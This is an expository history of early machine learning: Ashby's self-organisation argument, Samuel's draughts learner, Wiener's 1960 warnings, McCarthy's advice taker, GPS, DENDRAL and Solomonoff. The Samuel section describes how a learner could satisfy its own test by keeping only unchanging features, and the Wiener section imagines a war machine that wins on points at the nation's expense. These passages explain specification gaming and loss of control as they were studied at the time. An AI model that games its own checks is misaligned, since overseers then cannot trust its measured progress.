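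Minsky thought a learning scheme could be very general only if it used earlier results as parts of later ones. A teacher would have to order problems by difficulty, so that the machine could solve the first with what it started with, the second with simple combinations of methods from the first, and so on. Turing had hoped for the same kind of reuse in his P-type machine. The only alternatives Minsky saw were to give the machine advanced resources at the outset or to have it explore on a scale known only, perhaps, from biological evolution. He thought that even evolution must have acquired mechanisms early on for keeping useful groups of genes together.

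Minsky also considered a machine that could judge its own progress. A teacher who recognises only a finished solution gives no help along the way, so the machine might learn which situations tend to come before a reward and treat reaching them as a reward in itself. After enough training, it could do without the teacher. Minsky warned that the machine's values might then drift into a "nonadaptive" condition. If signals it has learned to treat as rewards can make other signals rewarding, the result is a feedback loop, which he thought would be profoundly difficult to keep stable. A self-improving program whose score arrives too rarely to learn from has a similar choice between waiting for that score, which it cannot alter, and using its own estimates, which may mislead it.

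The failure was probably not due only to slow computers. The experiments were tiny by later standards, and a faster machine would certainly have finished Friedberg's tasks sooner. But if each further task of the same difficulty multiplies the time by 300,000, a computer 300,000 times as fast can handle only one more task in the same number of hours. Minsky made a similar argument about chess, which has some 10^120 possible lines of play. He argued that even a computer made from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search them.

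More speed would therefore not have made blind search work, or a scoring scheme that did no better than blind search. The experiments are much weaker evidence about methods that keep the parts that work and reuse them. Friedberg and colleagues got good results from dividing a problem up, and Campaigne had only proposed combining successful programs. No one in 1961 could run such a method long enough to know whether it would keep finding useful parts or soon reach another flat region. Minsky argued for graded lessons on the basis of what learning must require, and supported his argument with a handful of small programs.

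Later work on program evolution kept Friedberg's scheme of generating programs, testing them and favouring what succeeds. In the genetic programming that John Koza developed around 1990, programs are trees in which each branch is a complete expression. The computer keeps a population of programs and makes new ones mainly by swapping branches between those that score well, much as Campaigne had suggested doing with lines of code. A branch can carry several instructions that work together, and counting how many test cases a program gets right guides the search better than a single pass-or-fail result. The score can still stay flat, because a program may need several new parts before any of them raises it. In recent systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a language model proposes the changes, so they are no longer blind, and most are at least things a programmer might try.

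## Machines that improve against a fixed standard, 1952–1967

Friedberg's Herman depended on a Teacher that could recognise a right answer. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that every intelligent machine needs something similar. His *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) identified intelligence with "appropriate selection", which means choosing the moves or answers that serve a goal. A random process can easily produce candidates, but picking the right ones is hard, and nobody can say which are right until someone has set a goal.

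Ashby had used this idea in 1952 to ask whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. The usual objection was that a machine can't have more skill than its designer puts in. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains why this holds only for some designs. A machine that works from its designer's list of good moves can't be better than the list, but one that tries many moves and remembers which succeeded can become better than its designer, who has to know what a win is but not how to get one.

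In 1956 Ashby described a general machine of this sort, which he called an intelligence-amplifier. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared it to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscles, and quoted Ashby's remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The designer therefore needs a way to stop at a right answer, so Ashby proposed a machine that comes to rest only when it meets the goal.

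Suppose a heating system has ten dials, and its owner wants every room between 18 and 21 degrees. Whenever a room is outside this range, a motor spins all the dials to new random positions. When every room is within the range, the motor stops, and the machine has found a setting that nobody knew beforehand. Ashby thought this kind of selection was very common, writing that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web).

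The search can be hopelessly slow. If only one of the ten billion settings works, the motor needs about ten billion spins. But if each dial controls one room and has its own motor that stops when that room is right, the search takes about 100 spins. Ashby discussed this difference, and Minsky called his treatment of search excellent. But Minsky doubted the value of "ultrastability", Ashby's name for the behaviour of a machine that keeps changing its settings until its important quantities stay within limits. It seemed to him "little more than the property of a machine to search until something stops it". Ashby's theory explains what the machine's standard does, but it does not make the search faster.

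Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, also concluded that no organisation is good in itself. The heating system's final setting is good for people who want warm rooms and bad for anyone who wants to store meat in them. A machine can therefore only become better at something in particular.

### Whether a machine can reorganise itself

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), Ashby noted that many people denied a machine could follow fixed laws and still reorganise itself. He thought the question mattered because the nervous system seemed to do both. By 1962 he had concluded that, strictly speaking, no machine reorganises itself.

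His argument needs very little mathematics. Let s be the complete state of a machine, and let f be the rule that gives its next state, f(s). Ashby took f to be the machine's organisation. If the machine could reorganise itself, its state would have to determine which rule it followed. Write f_s for the rule it follows in state s. One step is then

s → f_s(s)

The right-hand side depends only on s, so F(s) = f_s(s) defines a single rule F that never changes.

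A machine can seem to change its rule when part of its state is hidden. For example, a counter might display a number and have a hidden switch that starts at "up". It adds one at each step until it reaches 3, when the switch turns to "down" and it starts subtracting. Someone who sees only the display sees 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The number 2 leads first to 3 and later to 1, so the rule seems to have changed. When the switch is counted as part of the state, the rule stays the same, because "2, up" always leads to "3, down" and "2, down" always leads to "1, down".

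In Ashby's terms, the display is a machine S coupled to another machine x, the switch. S can seem to reorganise itself because x changes S's rule. Self-organisation can mean a change from a bad way of behaving to a good one, but Ashby wrote that "no machine can be self-organizing in this sense" (quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*). His homeostat, a device that recovered its balance after a disturbance, also relied on one part changing another. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper attributes the device's adaptation to an upper level that reorganised the lower one by making random changes.

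The argument is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to. S and x can be two parts of one computer's memory, so the "other machine" need not be a person or a separate device. The two parts can also act on each other, as when a program revises its own reviser. Both arrangements are consistent with Ashby's argument, and so is a machine that outplays its designer. The argument also applies to anything that follows fixed laws, including a brain if brains do, so it can't show that machines lack an ability that people have. Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, finds it remarkable that a paper on self-organising systems should claim there is really no such thing, and objects that Ashby's definition is not what most people mean by the word.

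The argument rules out a machine in which nothing stays fixed. Turing had made much the same point when he compared a learning machine's permanent rules to a constitution. If a learning machine improves by some standard, the improvement must come from its permanent rules, its starting state or an outside influence.

Yet the permanent rule may contain no goal. In a stored-program computer, the rule might be only the wiring that carries out instructions, while the goal is a number in memory that the program can overwrite. Ashby's proof that something stays fixed therefore does not show that the goal does. Later writers on self-rewriting machines took up this problem. Samuel had to decide which parts of his draughts program learning could change.

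### How Samuel's program chose a move

Arthur Samuel wrote his first draughts program for the IBM 701 in 1952. He finished a version that learned in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) compared two approaches to machine learning. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other was to design a highly organised system to learn only certain things. Samuel chose the organised system because he could build it at once, although each new application would need a new program. He thought the random networks of the day compared poorly even with a flatworm's nervous system, to which researchers had likened the digital computer.

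Draughts was too large for exhaustive search. Samuel estimated that following every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. So his program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached.

The program then worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to scores of 9 and 2, and move B allows replies that lead to 5 and 4. The program chooses B because its lowest score is 4, compared with 2 for A. Move A would lead to the 9 only if the opponent chose the weaker reply.

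The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It went further if the position was unsettled, for instance if a capture was due, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. It always stopped after 20 moves, when the memory set aside for look-ahead ran out. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

The score was a weighted sum:

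score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures the program's lead on one feature of the board, such as the number of squares its pieces can move to or its control of the centre, and each w is that feature's weight. Piece advantage compares the two sides' material, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces, and it favours exchanges when the program is ahead.

### Learning by remembering

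Samuel's simpler method was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games, together with the scores it had computed for them by looking ahead. If it had scored a position by searching three moves deep, and later reached the same position at the end of another three-move search, it used the stored score, which gave the new search an effective depth of six moves. It could then store the new result and use it to extend later searches further.

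Samuel found that with memory alone, the program could fail to make progress towards a win. With two kings against one, nearly every position is winning, so every move looks equally good and the program may never finish the game. He therefore reduced the magnitude of each score slightly for every move the program had looked ahead to reach it, which made it prefer quick wins to slow ones and slow defeats to quick ones. He wrote that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked such a sense of direction.

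The program also deleted stored positions that grew too old. Each position's age rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position.

With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance. But its middle game had hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least 20 times as many positions. At an average of 3.8 computer words each, these would fill about four million words, but he put the practical limit for the IBM 704 at roughly one million.

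### Alpha and Beta

Samuel's other method, which he called generalisation, changed the weights instead of storing positions. He ran the program as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel meant this drastic step to free Alpha from any local maximum it was stuck on.

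Alpha had to measure its mistakes to adjust its weights, but the only measure available was the scoring formula it was adjusting. Samuel's solution was to use look-ahead, since a score found by searching several moves ahead is usually more accurate than one taken directly from the board. After each move, Alpha subtracted the score it had saved for its previous position from the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. A negative delta meant that Alpha had overrated the earlier position or had since chosen a bad move. In either case, features that had counted in the position's favour seemed to need less weight, and features that had counted against it seemed to need more.

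Alpha did not correct the weights directly. It kept a figure C for each feature, recording how often the sign of the feature's contribution had agreed with the sign of delta. The update works as a running average:

new C = old C + (a − old C)/N

Here a is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they don't. N rises in steps from 16 to 256 as the feature is used, so early results change C more than later ones do. The feature with the largest C gets the weight 2^18. In the figures Samuel published, the exponents of the other weights are proportional to C, although his text gives a somewhat different rule.

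The table shows a single update with two features, mobility and control of the centre by kings. The C values and starting weights are similar to those Samuel's program reached after 42 games. N is 64, neither side is ahead in pieces, and the other features contribute nothing.

| | Mobility | Kings in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the saved position | +2 | −1 |
| C before | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Weight before | 2^18 = 262,144 | 2^16 = 65,536 |
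| Contribution to the score | +524,288 | −65,536 |
| Agrees with a negative delta? | no | yes |
| C after | 0.427 | 0.409 |
| Weight after | 2^18 = 262,144 | 2^17 = 131,072 |

The saved score is 458,752. If looking ahead from the next position gives 200,000, delta is −258,752. This is large enough to act on, because Alpha ignores only differences smaller than the average weight. Mobility had made the position look too good, so its C falls by (1 + 0.45)/64, while the C for kings rises by (1 − 0.40)/64. The new exponent for kings is 18 × 0.409/0.427, or about 17, which doubles the weight. With the new weights, the saved position would score 393,216, somewhat closer to the 200,000 found by looking ahead.

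Alpha could also change which features it counted. Samuel supplied 38, and Alpha used 16 at a time. After each move, the feature with the lowest C received a mark. A feature with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. Eleven of the 38 combined two simpler features, for example by registering whether the program was ahead on both. After 42 games, four of the five features with the largest weights were combinations.

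Samuel had to write every one of these features himself, so in Wilkes's terms he was still programming the machine's play indirectly. He would have preferred the program to generate its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also tried and failed to define some ideas that expert players seemed to use, so the program never included them.

### Why Samuel fixed the value of a piece

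Learning could change everything in the scoring formula except the piece-advantage term. Samuel regarded this term as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

Without the piece count, Alpha might have learned to satisfy its own test while playing no better. The method rewards weights that make a position's score agree with the score found by looking ahead. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that the program might achieve this by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. The score would then be the same before and after every move, so delta would always be zero and Alpha would have nothing to correct. The piece count prevents this because captures change it whether or not Alpha predicted them.

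The games against Beta also offered some protection, since a player that counted squares should lose to a competent one. But it is hard to tell from a lost game which weight was wrong, and an opponent with the same defect might lose just as often.

Samuel wrote that reversing the sign of the fixed term would make the program play "give-away" draughts, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would then only make it better at losing them. The learning procedure would be unchanged, which illustrates Ashby's claim that an organisation is good only relative to some goal.

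The piece count only approximated the goal of winning. A player wins at draughts by leaving the opponent unable to move, and the program tested for this separately. Being ahead on pieces usually helps, but the count gives no guidance when every line of play leaves it unchanged. This may be why, after 28 games, the generalising program had still not learned to win with two kings against one sheltering in a corner. A fixed term can therefore keep learning tied to the game but fail to guide the program in positions where progress towards winning does not change the term's value.

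### How well it played

Samuel gave Alpha's results in his first series of games against Beta, along with opinions of its play.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | approaching a better-than-average player |

Alpha had its worst results when it was playing its best, because Beta inherited Alpha's weights after losing and so improved too. The win rate therefore measured only whether Alpha's latest changes had helped. The weights were also unstable in the first series. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two regained it with their signs reversed.

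Samuel then swapped features less often and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. He also addressed a form of the credit-assignment problem, in which the program credited a spectacular move instead of the quiet moves that had prepared it. To correct this, he had Alpha compare scores over a longer run of moves when a single move made little difference. In the first 28 games of the new series Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and its weights stabilised. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from copying Alpha for some of the time.

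Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours to play draughts better than the person who wrote its program. This answered the objection Ashby had considered in 1952. It also fits awkwardly with his claim that selection can beat chance only "as a consequence of information received and processed". Alpha and Beta received no outside advice during their games, but the rules of draughts already determine which positions are won, so the program had to work out consequences rather than gather new facts. Ashby's claim still holds if the emphasis is on "processed", but it then sets no clear limit on what a machine might get out of information it already has.

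Much of the program's reputation came from one game. In the summer of 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best in the country. Nealey said no human opponent had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954, and noted that about the first thirty moves followed published play. He won a rematch the following year, and in the mid-1960s the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook later reached world-championship standard, disputed the description of Nealey as a master. One win against a good player was weak evidence for the common belief that computers had mastered draughts.

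Samuel himself claimed less in his 1967 sequel, writing that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay masters. He had replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features, and trained them on masters' recorded games. In 1959 he had used such games to test the program, and had refused to teach it standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play. By 1967 the standard for its learning was how well its choices matched those of expert players.

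### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw IBM's draughts program as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited its ability to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play as evidence that such machines escape "completely effective control". He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but argued that a machine can act much faster than people can understand it, so their criticism may come too late to be useful.

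Wiener was especially worried about a machine that learned to direct a war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

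Newspapers reported Wiener's warnings widely, and according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, some cast him as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had imagined machines taking control of mankind. Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. He allowed that a machine might one day modify those rules, or even design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed.

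Much of Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's examples. The man with the monkey's paw gets exactly what he asks for, as does the factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles. Neither outcome depends on a machine having a will of its own. Samuel had met a small version of this problem himself, since a program that counted squares would have satisfied the test he gave it. He had derived his subsidiary goals from rules he wrote, but still needed a fixed term to stop those goals becoming useless.

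Samuel had some reason to read Wiener differently. Wiener compared machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and he warned that the rule of machines that Butler foresaw was drawing nearer. Wiener also made too much of the draughts program. Samuel could not predict all its moves, but he still controlled it, because he could stop it, restore earlier weights and decide what its score would count. Even the bottle factory is a poor example of a machine acting too fast, because the owner has six months to look at the stock.

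Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about whether it is reassuring that a machine's purpose comes from people. Samuel argued that the machine can therefore have no purpose of its own. Wiener was in effect answering a different question, whether people can state a purpose accurately enough and notice a mistake in time. Even if Samuel was right about the source of the purpose, the machine could still be dangerous in the way Wiener feared. The danger depends on how fast the machine acts, how much harm it can do and whether anyone can undo it. A draughts program that took 30 seconds over a move and could harm nobody was weak evidence about machines that act quickly or can do serious or irreversible harm.

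Samuel never accepted Wiener's later writings. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that the later writings showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and he judged the fears largely unjustified. But he agreed with the earlier paper that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is a good description of an order for as many bottles as possible.

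## General methods against specialised knowledge, 1958–1971

In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, John McCarthy described the advice taker, a program that people would improve by talking to it. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) wrote that his long-term aim was to make programs that learn from experience as well as people do, and he thought few people realised how far away this was. In his view, it was easy to make a machine learn simple changes that its programmer had anticipated, as Samuel had done with the weights in his draughts program. But no scheme yet built or proposed could discover something as abstract as "the opposition", a principle of draughts about which side can force the other to give way.

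### Being told before learning

The one way McCarthy knew for a machine to learn arbitrary behaviour was to try out arbitrary behaviours. The machine could represent them as nerve nets, as Turing machines or, as Friedberg's Herman did, as ordinary programs. But McCarthy thought interesting behaviours were extremely rare among the possible ones. More importantly, a small and interesting change in behaviour seldom corresponded to a small change in the net or program. He compared this to heredity working through blueprints, where a mutation would usually produce a wart, parts that failed to meet, or a drawing that nobody could turn into an animal.

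Suppose a teacher wants a draughts program to keep its back row in place until it is ahead. In machine code the change might affect ten instructions of 20 bits each, and there are 2^200 ways to fill those 200 bits. If a formal language could express the same change in five symbols from a vocabulary of fifty, there would be only about 300 million candidates, or roughly 2^28. A computer could search through that many, and a teacher who knows the right sentence in the language can state it directly.

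McCarthy concluded that before a program can learn something, it must be "capable of being told it". He meant told by a teacher who needs no more knowledge of the program's insides than people need of each other's brains. Without that condition the principle would exclude nothing, because a programmer can type any learned state into any stored program. Samuel's program is a counter-example to the principle as McCarthy meant it, because it learned precise weights that nobody could have explained to it in such terms. The principle is more convincing for abstractions like the opposition, which McCarthy knew no way of expressing except in language.

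He listed five things that a system would need if it was to develop intelligence of a human order:

- It can represent every possible behaviour.
- It can express interesting changes in behaviour simply.
- It can improve all but the most routine aspects of its behaviour, including the mechanism that makes the improvements.
- It has, or develops, ideas of partial success, because clear successes and failures are too infrequent on hard problems.
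- It can create subroutines and use them as units, and can recognise a powerful one even though a subroutine is not usually good or bad in itself.

Herman met the first condition, within the limits of its memory, but little of the others. McCarthy worked mainly on the second, but his design also bears on the third. The Logic Theory Machine, an earlier program that proved theorems, had its heuristics written into its code. The advice taker would store its heuristics as sentences alongside its facts, so anyone could change how it reasoned by telling it something new. McCarthy hoped people might eventually tell it how to learn from experience. Its learning method would then also consist of sentences that later sentences could correct. A short list of standing orders and the routine that draws immediate conclusions would stay more or less fixed.

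### The way to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a man is at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program starts with the facts that the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. It is also given that anything at the desk is at home, and that people can walk within the home and drive within the county. From these premises it deduces that the man can walk to the car, that he will then be at the car, and that he can drive from there to the airport. Since he wants to be at the airport, the program derives the instruction to walk to the car and carries it out.

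McCarthy did not want the program to start with the sentence "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", because he thought supplying such sentences would be cheating. A person who knows 1,000 places in the county would need 499,500 of them, one for every pair, and nobody remembers them all.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, told the symposium that McCarthy's paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He objected that its example of getting to the airport ignored whether a taxi might be cheaper and when the flight left. He also raised a much harder problem: a machine with millions of facts has to pick out the few that are relevant to its question, and he did not believe any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy answered that his small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them there would make larger cases easy.

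Bar-Hillel had the stronger argument about relevance. McCarthy proposed to file rules under goals such as "want to be at x" and have the program look under the most specific heading first, but he admitted he had no complete method. A dozen or so premises are too few to show whether such a search stays manageable as the number of facts grows. Checking every pair among a million facts would take about 500 billion comparisons. In a later progress report, McCarthy and Minsky still described the advice taker as a program yet to be written, in a language for symbolic expressions that became LISP.

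McCarthy's impatience with arbitrary nets was part of a wider division. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the anthology *Computers and Thought* (1963), contrasted the builders of cognitive models with researchers who started from random networks. The network researchers wanted to find out how much a machine could learn if it started with very little. The model builders began with what they knew about how people solve problems, but they still had to decide whether to give a machine general methods or detailed knowledge of one field.

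### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw favoured general methods. They had written the Logic Theory Machine, and from 1957 they developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, partly to study how people solve problems. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) divides the program into a core and a set of "task environments". The core deals only with objects, which are situations such as a logical formula, and operators, which turn one object into another. Everything specific to logic or to a particular puzzle belongs in a task environment.

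GPS works by means–ends analysis. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks out a difference between them, and looks in a table for operators that reduce that kind of difference. If it cannot yet apply an operator, it makes meeting that operator's conditions a subgoal. On McCarthy's problem, a difference of twenty miles would lead to the operator "drive". Driving requires the man to be at his car, so GPS would make that a subgoal, find a difference of a few yards, and look up "walk".

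Newell's guide includes a run on a logic problem, which was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The solution takes three steps.

| Expression | Difference from the goal | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | "A and B" becomes "B and A" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | "if … then" where the goal has "or" | "if not A then B" becomes "A or B" |
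| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" becomes "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | |

Means–ends analysis is less helpful when a solution has to lead away from the goal for a while. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. At one point two people have to return to the starting side, which increases the difference between the current state and the goal.

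### Improving the table

Programmers wrote GPS's table of differences and operators by hand. In July 1959, Newell and Simon (1959) proposed that GPS do some of this work itself. Their report, *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, was written with Shaw and published as a book chapter in 1960.

A program can easily do part of the job by comparing an operator's two sides. In "A and B becomes B and A", only the positions of the letters change, so the operator goes under "position".

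Choosing the differences is harder, and the proposal was to make that choice another problem for GPS. Suppose there are twelve operators and the only difference GPS can detect is "not the same as the goal". All twelve operators then share one row of the table, so the table rules nothing out and there are 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible three-step sequences. If GPS can detect three differences, with four operators under each, the table leaves only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the problem of choosing differences, the object is the set of differences and the goal is a set that gives short rows. The fault "this row is too long" would call for an operator such as "split the difference into two".

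GPS would also need a table for the second problem, linking faults in a set of differences to ways of repairing them, and someone would have to supply it. A better table for logic would make GPS better at logic, but it would make GPS better at improving tables only if the same changes helped with the second problem, or if GPS also applied the procedure to the second table. The design allows this, since both tables have the same form. The proposal therefore allowed for recursive self-improvement, but included no evidence that one round of gains would make the next easier.

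The programs that Newell and his colleagues ran were more modest. In 1963, GPS-2-2 had two finished task environments, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and neither involved improving GPS. According to Newell's instructions, a programmer adding another task had to provide the table of connections, among other things. Newell also mentions "first steps" towards getting GPS to write programs. These used a separate GPS-like program called the Heuristic Coder.

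### Eleven kinds of task

George Ernst and Newell tested the program's generality in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They extended GPS until it could work on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, simple proofs in predicate logic, parsing sentences and completing letter series. It used one set of methods for all of them, which no earlier program had come close to doing.

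The researchers extending GPS wanted it to solve more kinds of problems, not harder ones, and the problems it solved were easy. In 1961, James Slagle's SAINT, a program written only for integration, had already solved much harder integrals than GPS did. A person also had to translate each task into objects, operators and differences before GPS could begin. This became more awkward as the range of tasks grew, because one representation had to be flexible enough to state every task and regular enough for GPS to find differences in it.

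The general machinery also used a lot of memory. In the version that Newell documented, each goal took 100 to 150 words, and the working space was at most 16,000 words. Fast memory could therefore hold at most about 160 goals, even with no room set aside for the expressions they referred to.

In a 1969 passage that Feigenbaum later quoted, Newell accepted that there was "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power", because every extra condition in a problem is something a method can exploit. Finding a word in an unsorted list of 100,000 may require reading all of them. If the list is alphabetical, repeatedly halving it takes at most 17 looks, but this method is unreliable on an unsorted list. The later no-free-lunch theorems are a related result about averages over all possible problems.

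### What DENDRAL needed to know

Feigenbaum reached his view of the trade-off by working on chemistry at Stanford with Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Their program, Heuristic DENDRAL, worked out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule up. Their paper *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) describes how they began with general methods and had to move away from them.

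The design had two general parts. A Structure Generator could list every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms, and a Predictor used the theory of mass spectrometry to calculate the spectrum each arrangement should produce. The team tested both on amino acids, using some general rules about which molecules are stable and a crude theory of how molecules break up.

| Amino acid | Possible structures | Stable structures | Candidates the program generated | Rank of the correct structure |
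|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 38 | 12 | 8 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

The number of possible structures grows quickly, even for small molecules. A simple amine (a compound containing nitrogen) has 8 possible structures with four carbon atoms and 1,238 with ten. The generator soon produced more candidates than the Predictor could test in a reasonable time.

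The team then tried having the Predictor check each partial structure as the generator built it, so that the program could abandon bad ones early. This failed, partly because the program made too many checks and each took a lot of computation. The Predictor's theory was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the generator started at the centre and worked outwards, so the theory helped least early on, when rejecting a structure would have saved the most work. The program contained the relevant knowledge, but not in a form that the search could use.

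Narrow rules worked better. A chemist can often tell from particular lines in a spectrum that a molecule contains a certain group of atoms. DENDRAL used such rules to identify groups beforehand, and the generator then treated each group as a single "superatom". For amines, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods could be up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones in the program. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, had already attributed much of the program's power to the "vast amount of chemical knowledge" that controlled its search. Feigenbaum later noted on his copy of *On Generality of Problem Solving* that the lesson "knowledge is power" had first appeared in print in that paper.

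The figure of 30,000 compares two sets of methods within DENDRAL on one family of molecules, not DENDRAL with GPS. The program matched the best human experts on some families of molecules, but on most of chemistry it performed "as a novice, or worse", because nobody had given it the rules for it.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Someone has to find those rules, which gave supporters of general methods their best argument. A specialised program is good at the tasks its builders prepared it for, but they have to do more work for each new field. An improvement to GPS's core could help with all eleven kinds of task. A general program might also carry what it learns from one task to another.

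Newell took up these connections in *Learning, Generality and Problem Solving*, a paper for the 1962 IFIP congress on computing. *Programs for Machine Learning* (1962), a proposal, kept learning and problem-solving techniques separate from the content of any particular problem, so that one system could handle many. Simon and Newell, reviewing their theory as it stood in 1970, wanted to study many tasks and extract the components of general intelligence that the tasks had in common. They could accept that experts need knowledge and still argue that a theory of intelligence should also explain how one mind can become expert in chemistry or in chess.

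GPS gave little support to this argument, because people prepared each of its tasks by hand and the program did not learn from one to the next. Newell evidently saw this as a limitation to overcome. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent much of his later career on what kept such models from being fully general, and in his last decade he worked on Soar, which he and his colleagues built to address those limits.

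Feigenbaum and colleagues also wanted to keep general methods. DENDRAL's special rules identified pieces of a molecule, but the general generator still had to assemble them in every plausible way. The researchers called the relationship between generality and expertise symbiotic, and favoured a version of the "big switch" theory, in which a general problem solver is largely a collection of specialists with a means of choosing among them. The range of such a solver can grow no faster than someone can add specialists.

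They recognised the difficulty, writing that learning how to acquire new heuristics might be a more important problem than tuning a specialist with them. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, June 1971) described a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, for studying how to get from data to plausible generalisations and then to a unified theory. If Meta-DENDRAL succeeded, it would take over some of the rule-finding that chemists had so far done for DENDRAL.

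## Can any machine learn everything? The proofs since 1956

Meta-DENDRAL looked for rules in one branch of chemistry. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, wanted a machine that could find patterns in any kind of data. His *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956) described a first design, which would learn arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Each example was a grid of 70 squares containing digits and signs. In some, a row of zeros and ones followed an equals sign, and the row underneath was identical. In others, the row followed a different sign, and the row underneath had the zeros and ones swapped. The machine then had to fill in the blank squares of a new grid.

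It would do this with small patterns. The pattern "a 1 goes below a 1" works in the copying examples but fails in the reversing ones. If the machine adds the equals sign, the pattern becomes "a 1 goes below a 1 that follows an equals sign", which has no counterexamples. The machine would keep the patterns that predicted well, combine them into new ones, test those, and repeat. Solomonoff believed that much human learning works this way. He also thought one could set such a machine to work on improving itself.

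Solomonoff wrote that the version he described could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* points out that his manuscript already stressed training sequences and the use of earlier solutions in harder problems. Minsky was still asking for both in 1961. Solomonoff later noted on his own copy that the model had some serious difficulties, and in 1980 he thought they had come from its rule for valuing patterns.

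### A weight for every program

Ray Solomonoff's answer was algorithmic probability, which Grace Solomonoff (2026) dates to 1960 in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. He gave the full account in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), where he proposed to judge a sequence of symbols by the lengths of the programs that would print it.

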